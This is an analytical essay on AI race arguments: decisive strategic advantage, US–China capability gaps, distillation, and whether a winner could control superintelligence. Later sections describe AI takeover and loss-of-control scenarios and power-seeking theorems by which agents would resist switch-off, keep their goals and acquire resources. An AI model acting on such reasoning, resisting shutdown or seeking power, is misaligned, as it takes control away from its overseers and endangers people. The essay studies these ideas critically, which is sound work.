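In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom coined the term decisive strategic advantage for a lead, in technology and in other ways, that is big enough to let its holder take over the whole world. Even a large lead can fall well short of that. A company can be years ahead of its competitors and make most of the sales in its market without being able to make any government obey it. A country can have far stronger armed forces than its enemy and still not get its way. Mateusz, in a post for the research group Convergence Analysis, cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in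 which the United States failed despite being more powerful than its opponents by all measures.

Advocates of racing seldom use Bostrom's term. Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, predicted a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "robust military superiority" in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. But Amodei's phrase could mean something weaker, since the United States has been militarily superior to most countries for decades without ruling them.

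In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out that a race needs a reachable goal, so there is no such thing as a GDP race. A decisive strategic advantage would be such a goal. If AI doesn't offer that advantage, the leader can't dominate all the countries behind it, and they may eventually catch up.

Mateusz separates four claims that people usually run together:

1. It is possible to build AI that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
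2. It would be good for the United States to get that advantage first, other things being equal.
3. The United States could build such AI in present conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
4. Trying to build it is the best way for the United States to make its values prevail, even if rivals respond with hostility.

Public debate is mostly about the fourth claim, with the others as background. No known law of nature forbids such a machine, so the first claim is easy to accept, but someone can accept it and still doubt the third. Mateusz doubts the third claim and describes what could happen if a government raced because it believed the claim and was wrong. Both sides might arm themselves with AI without either being able to win, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear weapons, and a war between them would be more destructive than before.

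Mateusz uses North Sentinel, a small island in the Bay of Bengal, to show how large the advantage might have to be. Its inhabitants, who number in the tens or hundreds, have stone-age technology and have violently resisted contact. Even the gap between them and an industrial country hasn't been enough for outsiders to impose their will in a morally acceptable way. The example depends on that moral condition, because any modern army could overrun the island in a day. Governments leave it alone because they have little to gain and don't want to kill the islanders. The case shows that superior technology doesn't by itself win cooperation, but it is much weaker evidence that a ruthless or frightened government couldn't use such technology to conquer.

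### How a lead of months could become decisive

The usual argument for premise 1 relies on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to replace people as the main source of progress. A developer could run many copies of such a system, each thinking much faster than a human. The developer's research would speed up and produce a better system, which would speed up the research again.

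A small lead could then matter a great deal. Suppose research runs ten times faster once a developer reaches this point, and the runner-up reaches it six months after the leader. The runner-up is still only six months behind by the calendar, but in those six months the leader has done research that would have taken five years at the old pace.

AI of this kind could do most or all of the work that people do, so the leader's economy and science would grow very quickly. In the last step, the leader could turn that growth into weapons that no rival could match, if it did so before its rivals caught up or interfered.

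Amodei's version is an "entente strategy", in which a coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI. The coalition would gain influence through military superiority and by sharing the benefits of AI with countries that supported its strategy. Mateusz notes that most other advocates of racing say little about what the winner should do with its lead. Sharing the benefits doesn't require a decisive strategic advantage, only something that other countries want. Offering rivals a share too would raise the value of coming second, which weakens the incentive to race in the RAND model of Abraham and colleagues.

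According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, these ideas spread beyond AI companies and became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT's release, and American policy came to centre on restricting China's supply of advanced chips.

AI is already speeding up some AI research. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers have all said this about their own models. These are companies' accounts of their own products, and a speed-up can fade. Progress can keep accelerating only if each new system speeds up research by more than the difficulty of the next improvement increases.

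The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, doubt that this will happen. They say diminishing returns are normal in technology, and hardware, industrial capacity and electricity will probably set the final limits. Rivals could also catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum leave the question more open, because better algorithms may escape the diminishing returns that affect extra chips and data. They add that a sudden acceleration would make it harder for anyone to keep control of the result. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman give this as one reason the race defeats itself.

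### Atom bombs and stealth bombers

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander compares AI with earlier technologies to judge whether it would be an exception. Thomas Edison perhaps won the race for electricity, and he got rich, but the balance of power didn't change and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, and Toyota later became just as important. If AI is only as transformative as electricity, cars or computers, Alexander sees no reason to think that a country must get it first.

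Alexander thinks AI resembles stealth bombers more than nuclear weapons. A country either had nuclear weapons or didn't, and nobody could build a slightly worse atom bomb that destroyed half a city. When the United States invented stealth bombers, its enemies still had planes that were slightly worse and slightly less stealthy. Similarly, a country two years behind in AI still has AI, but a worse version. Alexander makes one exception, which is if AI that reaches some threshold improves itself so fast that everyone below the threshold has effectively nothing. He is sceptical of this while computing power is often the limiting resource.

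His test is useful, but gradual progress can add up. This year's bomber may be only slightly better than last year's, but biplanes would be hopeless against it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar point with numbered levels of capability. A developer at level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 even if no single step between levels would be decisive. So premise 1 can hold without a sudden threshold, as long as a leader can get far enough ahead and stay there long enough.

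Even a weapon that no other country has may not give a country a decisive lead. America's nuclear monopoly lasted just four years, as Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* points out, and in that time the Soviet Union tightened its hold on eastern Europe. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader could make its military advantage permanent only by conquering its rival, by destroying its ability to do AI research and then watching it indefinitely, or by threatening it with annihilation. A government that talks about "winning" should say whether it plans to do any of these.

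The leading state's rival would also have nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI would provide neither a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared country's nuclear forces nor a perfect defence against them. An attacker couldn't test such a complicated operation under real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Even a state with a massive economic and conventional military lead therefore couldn't safely invade a nuclear peer.

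This is a strong objection to the military step, at least for the kinds of attack we can foresee. It's less clear that nuclear weapons would protect a country from other threats. Fearon himself worries that AGI could let individuals and small groups subvert whole societies. If they could, a state with better AI might be able to disable a rival politically without attacking its missiles.

A rival that expects to lose has other options too. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention sabotage and missile strikes on data centres, which could stop the work there almost immediately. They also mention theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and a thief would need to run the model. AI companies generally reach only the second or third level on a five-level security scale, where the fifth means protection against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. A thief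 with enough chips and skill could therefore eliminate most of a lead with a single theft.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use these doubts to revise the game that advocates of racing describe. In their table, each side gets 3 if neither races. Advocates would give a side that races alone 4, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give it 3, because even a lone racer may fail to gain a decisive advantage. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does. This is true only because racing and restraint tie at 3 if the other side holds back. If the other side races, racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0, so racing is never the worse choice. Their case for restraint therefore depends on their further claims that one side's restraint makes the other less likely to race, and that both sides can use deterrence and agreements.

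### Several contests instead of one

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), former Pentagon official Colin Kahl argues that there is no single finish line, that the United States and China are on different paths to AI leadership, and that neither can achieve true dominance. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, which he wrote earlier with Mitre, lists five contests: innovation, the use of AI in national security, its use in the economy, influence over the technology that the rest of the world adopts, and a race to the bottom. A country could have the best model and still be slow to use it in its factories or armed forces.

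Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly could reply that a good enough AI would also help its owner win the other contests, for example by designing the factories. So the contests are less separate the further ahead the leader's AI is. With today's small gaps, they look fairly separate.

Markets give even less reason to expect one winner. The economist Jason Furman, interviewed by Sweet (2026) in *Who'll win AI race?*, expects constant racing without a finish line. Companies such as Google and Meta became dominant partly through network effects, in which a service becomes more useful as more people join it. If your friends were on Facebook, you needed to be there too. But one person can use ChatGPT while a friend uses Claude, and so far both can switch fairly easily. Furman compares better models to cars that can go 300, then 400, then 500 miles an hour, an improvement that matters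 to racing drivers but hardly to anyone else.

Furman makes an exception for cybersecurity and espionage, where "the second best just may not work". This qualifies Alexander's comparison with bombers, since a technology that improves gradually can still have uses in which only the best version succeeds. An attacker that finds a flaw in a bank's software before the defender does can get in, even if its system is only slightly better. This is a good reason to value a lead, but breaking into a rival's computers gives much less power than ruling the rival would.

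### How far behind the followers are

Researchers usually measure a lead by how long ago the leader was as good as the follower is now. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. The forward-looking gap matters more to a leader that hopes to exploit its advantage, but it has to be forecast, so nearly all published figures measure the backward-looking gap.

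Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that the research organisation Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months between the Chinese model GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could grow to nine. In October 2026, Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). An expert at the Council on Foreign Relations said that a joint US and British assessment put the Chinese model Kimi K3 about six months behind in cybersecurity, where Furman thinks being best matters most.

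Researchers disagree about how the gap between US and Chinese AI is changing. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind and the gap widening, but The Decoder noted that an independent index showed the gap holding fairly steady. Britain's AI Security Institute found the gap shrinking, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. The institute put China's leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

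Part of the disagreement comes from differences between tests. Håvard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found Chinese models four to six months behind on tests with published questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. His explanation, reported in Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*, is that Chinese labs appear to "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. Release dates also matter, because American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the American lead for this reason.

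Percentages can make the gap look very small. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reported that a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench while Anthropic's scored 83.4. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, Tom's Hardware reported 65 points for the leading American model and 47 for the leading Chinese one, a difference of 28%. Scores on an easy test bunch together near the top, so a 3% gap may reflect the test more than the models. Time is a better unit, but as in the example of tenfold research, a steady six-month lag would hide a rapidly growing difference in capability if both sides were speeding up.

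### How a lead leaks

The United States spends heavily to keep its lead. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the top US labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on how capabilities have grown with computing power, the institute calculated that this should give the US labs a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling would add a little over three months. The institute estimated that Chinese developers recover about 6.5 of the 13 months through distillation.

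Toner (2026) told the US Senate that distillation means prompting one AI model to produce outputs that can serve as training data for another. The think tank CNAS (2026) notes that the copier can target particular skills by choosing what to ask. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million such exchanges. In September 2026 it reported more than 180 million messages to five companies in five months. Distillation can work well even on a modest scale. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* describes a small DeepSeek model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from a stronger DeepSeek model.

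Competitors can learn from a model's release even when they can't copy its outputs. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which did more computation before it answered. The company said little about its methods, but Arbel and Tokson argue that the release showed rivals that the approach worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. On this view, a leader that moves faster also speeds up its competitors.

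Some technologies spread much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and the extreme ultraviolet machines that print advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and practical knowledge that is hard to write down. AI is partly protected in the same way because it needs advanced chips, but its ideas spread through papers, commercial access to models and researchers who change jobs.

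Copying other companies' models also has limits. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling them. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, one reason was that he thought distillation could narrow the gap with competitors but would make it hard to overtake them. Distillation may also be getting harder. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them.

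### Growth against leakage

A simple calculation shows what is in dispute. Measure the lead in units of the progress that the follower would make by itself in a month at today's pace, and suppose it is now 6 units. Each month the leader gains 0.6 units from having more chips. It also gains a fraction r of its existing lead, because its better AI speeds up its research, while the follower recovers a fraction c of the lead by copying. The monthly change in a lead of L is then

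0.6 + (r − c)L

The numbers are invented, apart from a starting lead close to the measured one.

| Gain from better AI, r | Loss to copying, c | Lead after one year | Lead after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 6 | 6 |
| 5% | 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 15% | 10% | 20 | 46 |
| 0% | 1% | 12 | 18 |

In the first row, the leader's extra chips just offset what leaks. In the second row, AI speeds up the leader's research, but the lead never exceeds 12. The lead grows without limit only when r is at least as large as c, as in the third row. The last row has no self-improvement, but the lead still triples in two years because nine tenths of the copying has stopped.

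People who believe in a decisive lead therefore have to show that AI accelerates AI research and that the leader gains from this faster than others can copy its progress. They also have to show that this continues until the lead is large enough to dominate a nuclear-armed rival that may steal the model or attack first. Nobody seems to know how large that is. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead was far enough and got no clear answer. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months "every month counts". Every month would count if a few months could settle the outcome, but a short lead is no evidence that they could.

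Sceptics have to show that rivals will keep catching up when a lead matters most. Most of their evidence comes from years in which American companies sold access to their best models, or at least announced what those models could do. A developer that believed it was close to a decisive advantage would have good reason to stop doing both and keep its best systems for its own research. Rivals would then have to rely on spies, departing employees and their own ideas, and no one has measured how quickly they could catch up by those means alone.

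## Whether the winner would control what it built

Even if a lead can be decisive, the argument for racing depends on premise 2, that whoever builds the system controls it. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it doesn't matter who builds one first.

### Arms races and suicide races

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who is also president of the Future of Life Institute, wrote *The Hopium Wars* (2024) to oppose Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies to get ahead in AI. He defines an arms race as one in which the winner ends up better off than the loser. In a suicide race, both sides lose massively if either one crosses the finish line. His argument that AGI belongs in the second category runs roughly as follows:

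1. If developers keep racing, somebody will build AGI before anybody knows how to control it.
2. AGI that nobody controls will take power from everyone, including the people who built it.
3. Therefore the winner will be no better off than the loser.

The argument depends mainly on premise 1. Tegmark points out that Amodei and Aschenbrenner accept that smarter-than-human machines could take over the Earth, and only predict that they won't lose control of theirs. His own prediction rests on two trends. Researchers' forecasts of AGI had moved from decades away to years away, and control had proved harder than many of them expected. These trends are reasons for worry, but they don't show that a solution to the control problem will come too late.

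Tegmark also challenges companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. He argues that a company is lying if it says it has a plan but must hide it from competitors, because a company that loses the race is better off if the winner can control its AGI. But a company could have an honest reason for secrecy, such as a concern that the plan's details would also help competitors build AGI faster.

If the argument is right, governments don't need to trust each other to hold back. Tegmark said in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) that no government, including China's, has an incentive to build AGI that takes away all its power. He wants each country to adopt safety standards out of self-interest, as countries did for drugs and aircraft, and to allow AGI only when its developer can quantify the risk. Meanwhile, countries would develop "tool AI", which people can control and use for specific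 goals. He expects this to make both the United States and China much richer than either could become by dominating the planet, so he is in effect telling them to pursue absolute gains.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reach a more extreme conclusion in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a sufficiently smart AI will develop goals of its own that conflict with ours, and that a superintelligence would easily win. Their central claim, quoted in Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die*, applies to any group "anywhere on the planet" that builds one with "anything remotely like current techniques". On this view, a careful democracy and a reckless dictatorship would get the same result. Because the claim is limited to such techniques, it leaves open the possibility that a better method could make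 control possible, and then it might matter again who came first.

A review in Lawfare calls the book's thesis unproven. It says the risk depends on how hard alignment is (getting an AI to have the goals its developers intend), whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. Of these, the difficulty of alignment matters most for the race. If alignment is hard but possible, some developers could succeed where others would fail, so it would matter a great deal who won.

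### If control is likely but not certain

Many AI researchers fall between confidence and despair. A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, for example, says that existing techniques can probably align early AGI, at least under ideal circumstances, but that researchers probably won't soon be able to predict whether a particular attempt will work.

As an invented example, suppose a government values a win at 1 if it keeps control of its AI and at 0 if it doesn't. It also values a rival's victory at 0, because it thinks that would be as bad as losing control. It values a world in which nobody builds superintelligence at 0.8.

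| Chance of keeping control | Its own win | A rival's win | Nobody builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 90% | 0.9 | 0 | 0.8 |

Who wins is irrelevant only in the top row. At 50%, this government would much rather win than lose, but would prefer that nobody built superintelligence. At 90%, it would build even without a rival. So Tegmark's conclusion that the winner is no better off holds only if control is practically hopeless, while the case for everyone holding back can hold even when the odds of control are much better.

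Control may also depend on how capable the system is. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a plan for AI developers, uses "Max-C" for the most capable AI that developers could still control effectively. A developer that stopped there could win advantages such as faster research or better weapons without losing control, which is a fair objection to treating every AI race as a suicide race. But that developer would have to trust its rival to stop there too, and nobody knows in advance where the limit is.

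### The Manhattan Trap

Advocates of racing usually assume that superintelligence would give the first state to develop it a decisive military advantage, and that rival states know this. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument, and also assumes that states act rationally and care mainly about their own survival. It argues that these same assumptions make a race dangerous in three ways.

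One danger is war. If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, China and Russia would have reason to stop an American project before it succeeded. They could strike its data centres and chip factories, and hope that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which the United States might avoid this:

- Its rivals might not understand what was at stake, but then it would have nobody to race against.
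- It might keep the project secret, but it would need data centres, electricity and supply chains that rivals could observe.
- Its rivals might hold off because they expected to win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

Better protection against theft wouldn't remove the danger, because rivals that can't steal the project's results have more reason to attack. These arguments explain why a state might start a war, but they are weaker evidence that one would. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that an attack leading to full nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the attacker as letting the United States succeed.

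Another danger is loss of control. A system that could defeat the armed forces of a great power could also defeat the state that built it. The system would probably have to improve extremely fast to gain a decisive advantage, since rivals could otherwise catch up or interfere. That would leave little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that worked on a weaker system might fail on a far more capable one. A stronger case for premise 1 therefore weakens the case for premise 2, though the connection isn't strict, because a leader could also pull away gradually. Katzke and Futerman think that is less likely, since rivals would see it coming.

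The last danger is to the winner's own political system. One company, one project leader or part of the national security establishment might control the AI. Whoever did would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country as well as over foreigners, which would make a coup much easier. Soldiers can refuse illegal orders, but a superintelligence would do so only if its designers had given it principles that override its operators' instructions. A secret race allows little of the time and public scrutiny needed to work out those principles.

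This is a powerful objection to racing in order to save democracy, because "America controls it" doesn't specify which Americans control it. The objection has less force for a dictator, who might welcome a tool that made his rule secure, so of the three dangers, this one gives Chinese leaders the least reason to hold back.

### A trust dilemma

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each country therefore does best by matching its rival. This isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because a country gets less from racing alone than it does when both hold back.

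*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) shows that the type of game depends on the size of the risk and on whether two racers are more dangerous than one. The following payoffs reproduce its results. Suppose starting recursive self-improvement gives the side that does it a benefit of 1 and lowers each side's payoff by r, while both get 0 if neither starts.

- If the risks add up and r is 3/4, racing alone gives 0.25, but if both race each gets −0.5. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
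- If the risks add up and r is 3/2, racing is a mistake whatever the other side does.
- If the second racer adds no risk and r is 3/2, racing alone gives −0.5, which is worse than 0. But if the rival races anyway, joining in gives −0.5 and holding back gives −1.5. This is a trust dilemma.

Countries are therefore in a trust dilemma of this kind only if one racer is enough to create a large danger. Extinction is plausibly such a danger, since it can happen only once, but a smaller danger could leave the countries in a prisoner's dilemma.

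The payoffs also determine how much each side must trust the other for holding back to be the better choice. In Katzke and Futerman's example, if t is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10t and racing is worth 1 + t, so holding back is better when t is above about 11%. This supports their claim that inspections could make an agreement possible even if they were far from perfect.

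Another of their examples is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States is about to develop superintelligence and is 90% confident that it can control it. It thinks China has a 20% chance of building one if the United States holds back, and it regards Chinese dominance as no better than a system that nobody controls. It therefore builds, because the chance of the worst outcome is 10% if it builds and 20% if it doesn't. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

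This is the best case for preferring a risky win to subordination. Subordination might also be permanent. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that a dictator with superintelligence could have a perfectly obedient robot army and police force, and never again have to fear a coup or a popular revolt. But in this example, the United States should hold back if its chance of losing control were 30% instead of 10%. It should be even more cautious if it considers extinction worse than subordination, which Roussel and colleagues represent in their cost term C.

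Katzke and Futerman would reply that the example leaves out war and the threat to democracy. If the United States had a 90% chance of escaping each of the three dangers, it would have about a 73% chance of escaping all of them. It would then need to be only 73% sure, rather than 90%, that China would hold back, though even that would take serious inspection. Katzke and Futerman think such inspection is feasible because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that other countries could see. They concede that inspection could become harder if developers learned to train such a system in many places at once, or with far less computing power.

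### Spending a lead on safety

Many advocates of racing agree that control will be difficult and say this is why a careful developer must be ahead. Aschenbrenner writes that a leader can "cash in" part of its lead, for example by pausing for six months while its researchers make the system safer. He thinks a lead of two years instead of two months could easily be decisive.

Suppose a leader could build superintelligence today with a 50% chance of losing control, and that nine months of safety work would steadily reduce the chance to 5%. Its rival does no safety work and will be ready to build when the lead runs out. The table uses these invented risks to show what happens if the leader does as much safety work as it can while still building first.

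| Lead | Safety work before building | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 9 months, with 3 to spare | 5% |
| 7 months | 7 months | 15% |
| 4 months | 4 months | 30% |

A twelve-month lead is long enough to finish the nine months of work. If a leader with a four-month lead insisted on finishing, its rival would build first, at a 50% risk, while the leader still needed another five months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* puts the American lead over Chinese companies at seven months, which is in line with most measured gaps between models and too short to finish the work.

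Some safety work doesn't require a pause. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that worrying about AI safety would affect the American lead so little that it isn't clear whether the effect would be good or bad. That may be true of rules that developers can follow while they keep working, but not of a nine-month halt.

A leader that can't keep secrets may lose less of its advantage by pausing. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* explains that if Chinese progress comes mostly from leaked American models and methods, Chinese developers will slow down when American ones do. The leader would therefore lose almost none of its advantage by slowing down early. If the leader had good security, its rival would keep advancing at its own pace during a pause.

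The four-month case also shows why people worry about careless rivals. If the rival is certain to build at a 50% risk, the world is safer if the leader builds first at 30%. But each side can say this about the other, and they can't both be the more careful one. Tegmark describes a camp within the AI safety community that wants to "race to superintelligence safely", typically because its members think superintelligence is inevitable and had better come from their own group. That argument depends on whether it is inevitable. If the rival would have waited nine months if the leader had, the race has raised the risk from 5% to 30%.

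Getting a lead can also create a security dilemma. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises an imaginary developer to scale up its AI aggressively first and decide later whether to automate its research safely, join a long coordinated pause or shut itself down. A competitor who saw only the first stage would have good reason to speed up.

People who have planned in detail how to use a lead are not very optimistic. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* covers a case in which a responsible company is one to twelve months ahead and uses most of that time for a pause. The pause would begin when the company's AI was capable enough to take over safety research, because each month would then produce the most useful work. The paper still says that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the plan's most likely outcome, and that real companies will probably behave less sensibly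 than the one it describes.

Even if the leader with a twelve-month lead succeeds, its rival will be ready three months later with a system that has a 50% chance of escaping control. The writer Gwern, in *Winning arms races*, asks supporters of a race what good it does to reach AGI first and then stand by while others catch up. The roadmap gives several answers. The leader could share its safety methods, which would help only if racing competitors could use them without too much extra time or expense, or it could persuade governments to require them. It could also outgrow its rivals or sabotage them, but that would take something close to a decisive advantage, so safety would depend on premise 1 as well as premise 2. Once an American victory was certain, Aschenbrenner would offer China a deal that included a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs.

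International agreement could provide far more time for safety work than any company's lead. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates that a leading company might have two to nine months to spend on safety, the US government could secure one to three years, and strong international cooperation could provide ten. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (July 2026) recommends such cooperation, with the American and Chinese governments acting decisively to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the slowdown would be verified, and companies in several countries would continue to develop AI slowly.

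Aschenbrenner calls the hope for such a treaty "fanciful". He notes that arms control in the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in AI were decisive, a country that broke the treaty could gain everything. This objection is serious, but it assumes that the cheater could control what it built. A secret crash programme would have little time for safety work. A government that understood the risk of losing control would therefore find cheating much less attractive than Aschenbrenner suggests, though one that thought the risk imaginary would still be tempted.

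## Whether advanced agents would want to be the most powerful

An AI system that escaped its builders' control could become a competitor. The argument for racing would apply to that system only if it met premise 3, which means it would have to value being ahead much more than sharing in the result.

### Why very different goals call for the same means

The best-known reason to expect advanced AI systems to seek power is the thesis of instrumental convergence. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to survive, keep that goal unchanged, improve itself and acquire resources. Bostrom later gave a similar list that also included developing better technology.

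Bostrom combines this with the orthogonality thesis, which says that an intelligent agent could have any final goal. Being intelligent therefore gives a machine no reason to be kind or vain. Bostrom thinks we can often guess the means a machine would use, even if we can't guess its goals. Suppose an AI system wants only to calculate the digits of pi. More computers would let it calculate more digits, so it would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to eliminate anyone who might interfere. Humans could threaten it, and they are made of matter it could use. On this account, an AI system could try to dominate the world without envy or pride.

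### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states part of this argument mathematically. In a simplified version of its main example, an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a room with two places, A and B, and stay in whichever it prefers.

- Switch off
  - Off for ever
- Enter the room
  - Stay at A for ever
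  - Stay at B for ever

Suppose the agent cares only about where it ends up. It could rank Off, A and B in six ways, and each comes first in two of them. Entering the room is therefore best for four of the six possible goals. If the room had ten places instead of two, entering would be best for ten elevenths of the possible goals.

The general proof swaps the values a goal assigns to outcomes. If a goal makes switching off best, exchanging the values of Off and A produces a goal that makes entering best. Every goal that favours switching off has such a counterpart, and the goals that put B first are left over. When Turner and colleagues say that "most" goals favour keeping options open, they mean that if we shuffle a goal's values among the outcomes in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals favour the branch with more options as favour the other branch.

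They define an agent's power in a given position as, roughly, the best result it could get from there, averaged over many possible goals. If each final state is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2. The room has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two random values. With n places to choose from, the power is n/(n + 1), so ten places give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99. More options still add power, but in this example an agent is soon close to the maximum of 1.

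Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from switching them off if they could. The researchers also conjecture, but don't prove, that far-sighted agents would tend to accumulate resources at others' expense. The original theorems cover only agents that always choose perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends them to many imperfect ways of making decisions.

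Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses fewer assumptions about goals to defend what he calls a kernel of truth in the idea that agents seek power by default. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do from another, and more, an agent with a random goal will probably choose the first. If extra money or computing power would improve the agent's chances of success whatever its goal, it is practically certain to choose them, and would even run a small risk to get them.

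Tarsney concedes that most real actions close off some possibilities while opening others, so we can't say which action gives an agent more power unless we know what it wants. He thinks instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

### Some power, as much as possible, or more than anyone else

People who argue about power-seeking AI often run three claims together:

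1. An agent wants some power.
2. It wants as much power as it can get.
3. It wants more power than anyone else.

A delivery robot that wants a charged battery and working wheels wants some power. An agent built to calculate as many digits of pi as possible wants all the power it can get, since more computers mean more digits, but it doesn't care whether it has more than other agents. An agent values being ahead for its own sake only if it would give up computers just to stay ahead of another agent.

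The theorems are evidence for the first claim and, in some situations, for the second. They don't establish the third, because the basic model has only one agent, with no others to surpass. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they don't yet understand formally when seeking power would take power away from others. Gallow adds in *Instrumental Divergence* that if power means the ability to get what one wants, there is no reason to assume that an AI system's power and humanity's are zero-sum.

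The first two claims also need more support than people usually give them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that power can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow makes a similar point that doesn't depend on morality. Being a billionaire might help him, but he doesn't try to become one because he would rather have the time. Thorstad also argues that even an agent that does pursue power may not pursue it far enough to permanently disempower humanity.

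Gallow tests the thesis by asking what a perfectly rational agent would do if we picked its desires at random. He finds that the agent is equally likely to prefer either of two courses of action with different consequences. But he also finds that, in at least some kinds of decision, it tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires, and to choose actions that allow more choices later. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the second tendency, arguing that a rational agent needn't tend to preserve its goals.

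A simple game shows where the bias towards later choices comes from. Each day, the agent can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for a different prize the next day. If there are five prizes and the agent's tastes are random, the first prize has a 20% chance of being its favourite, so there is an 80% chance that it waits.

But a bias towards having more choices can lead an agent to risk its own survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Gallow calculates that an agent with random desires will probably play, despite a one-in-six chance of death, because playing can lead to many more choices. He also doubts that the bias would lead an agent to get rid of humans. Many of an agent's choices come from dealing with other people, so a world without them might offer fewer.

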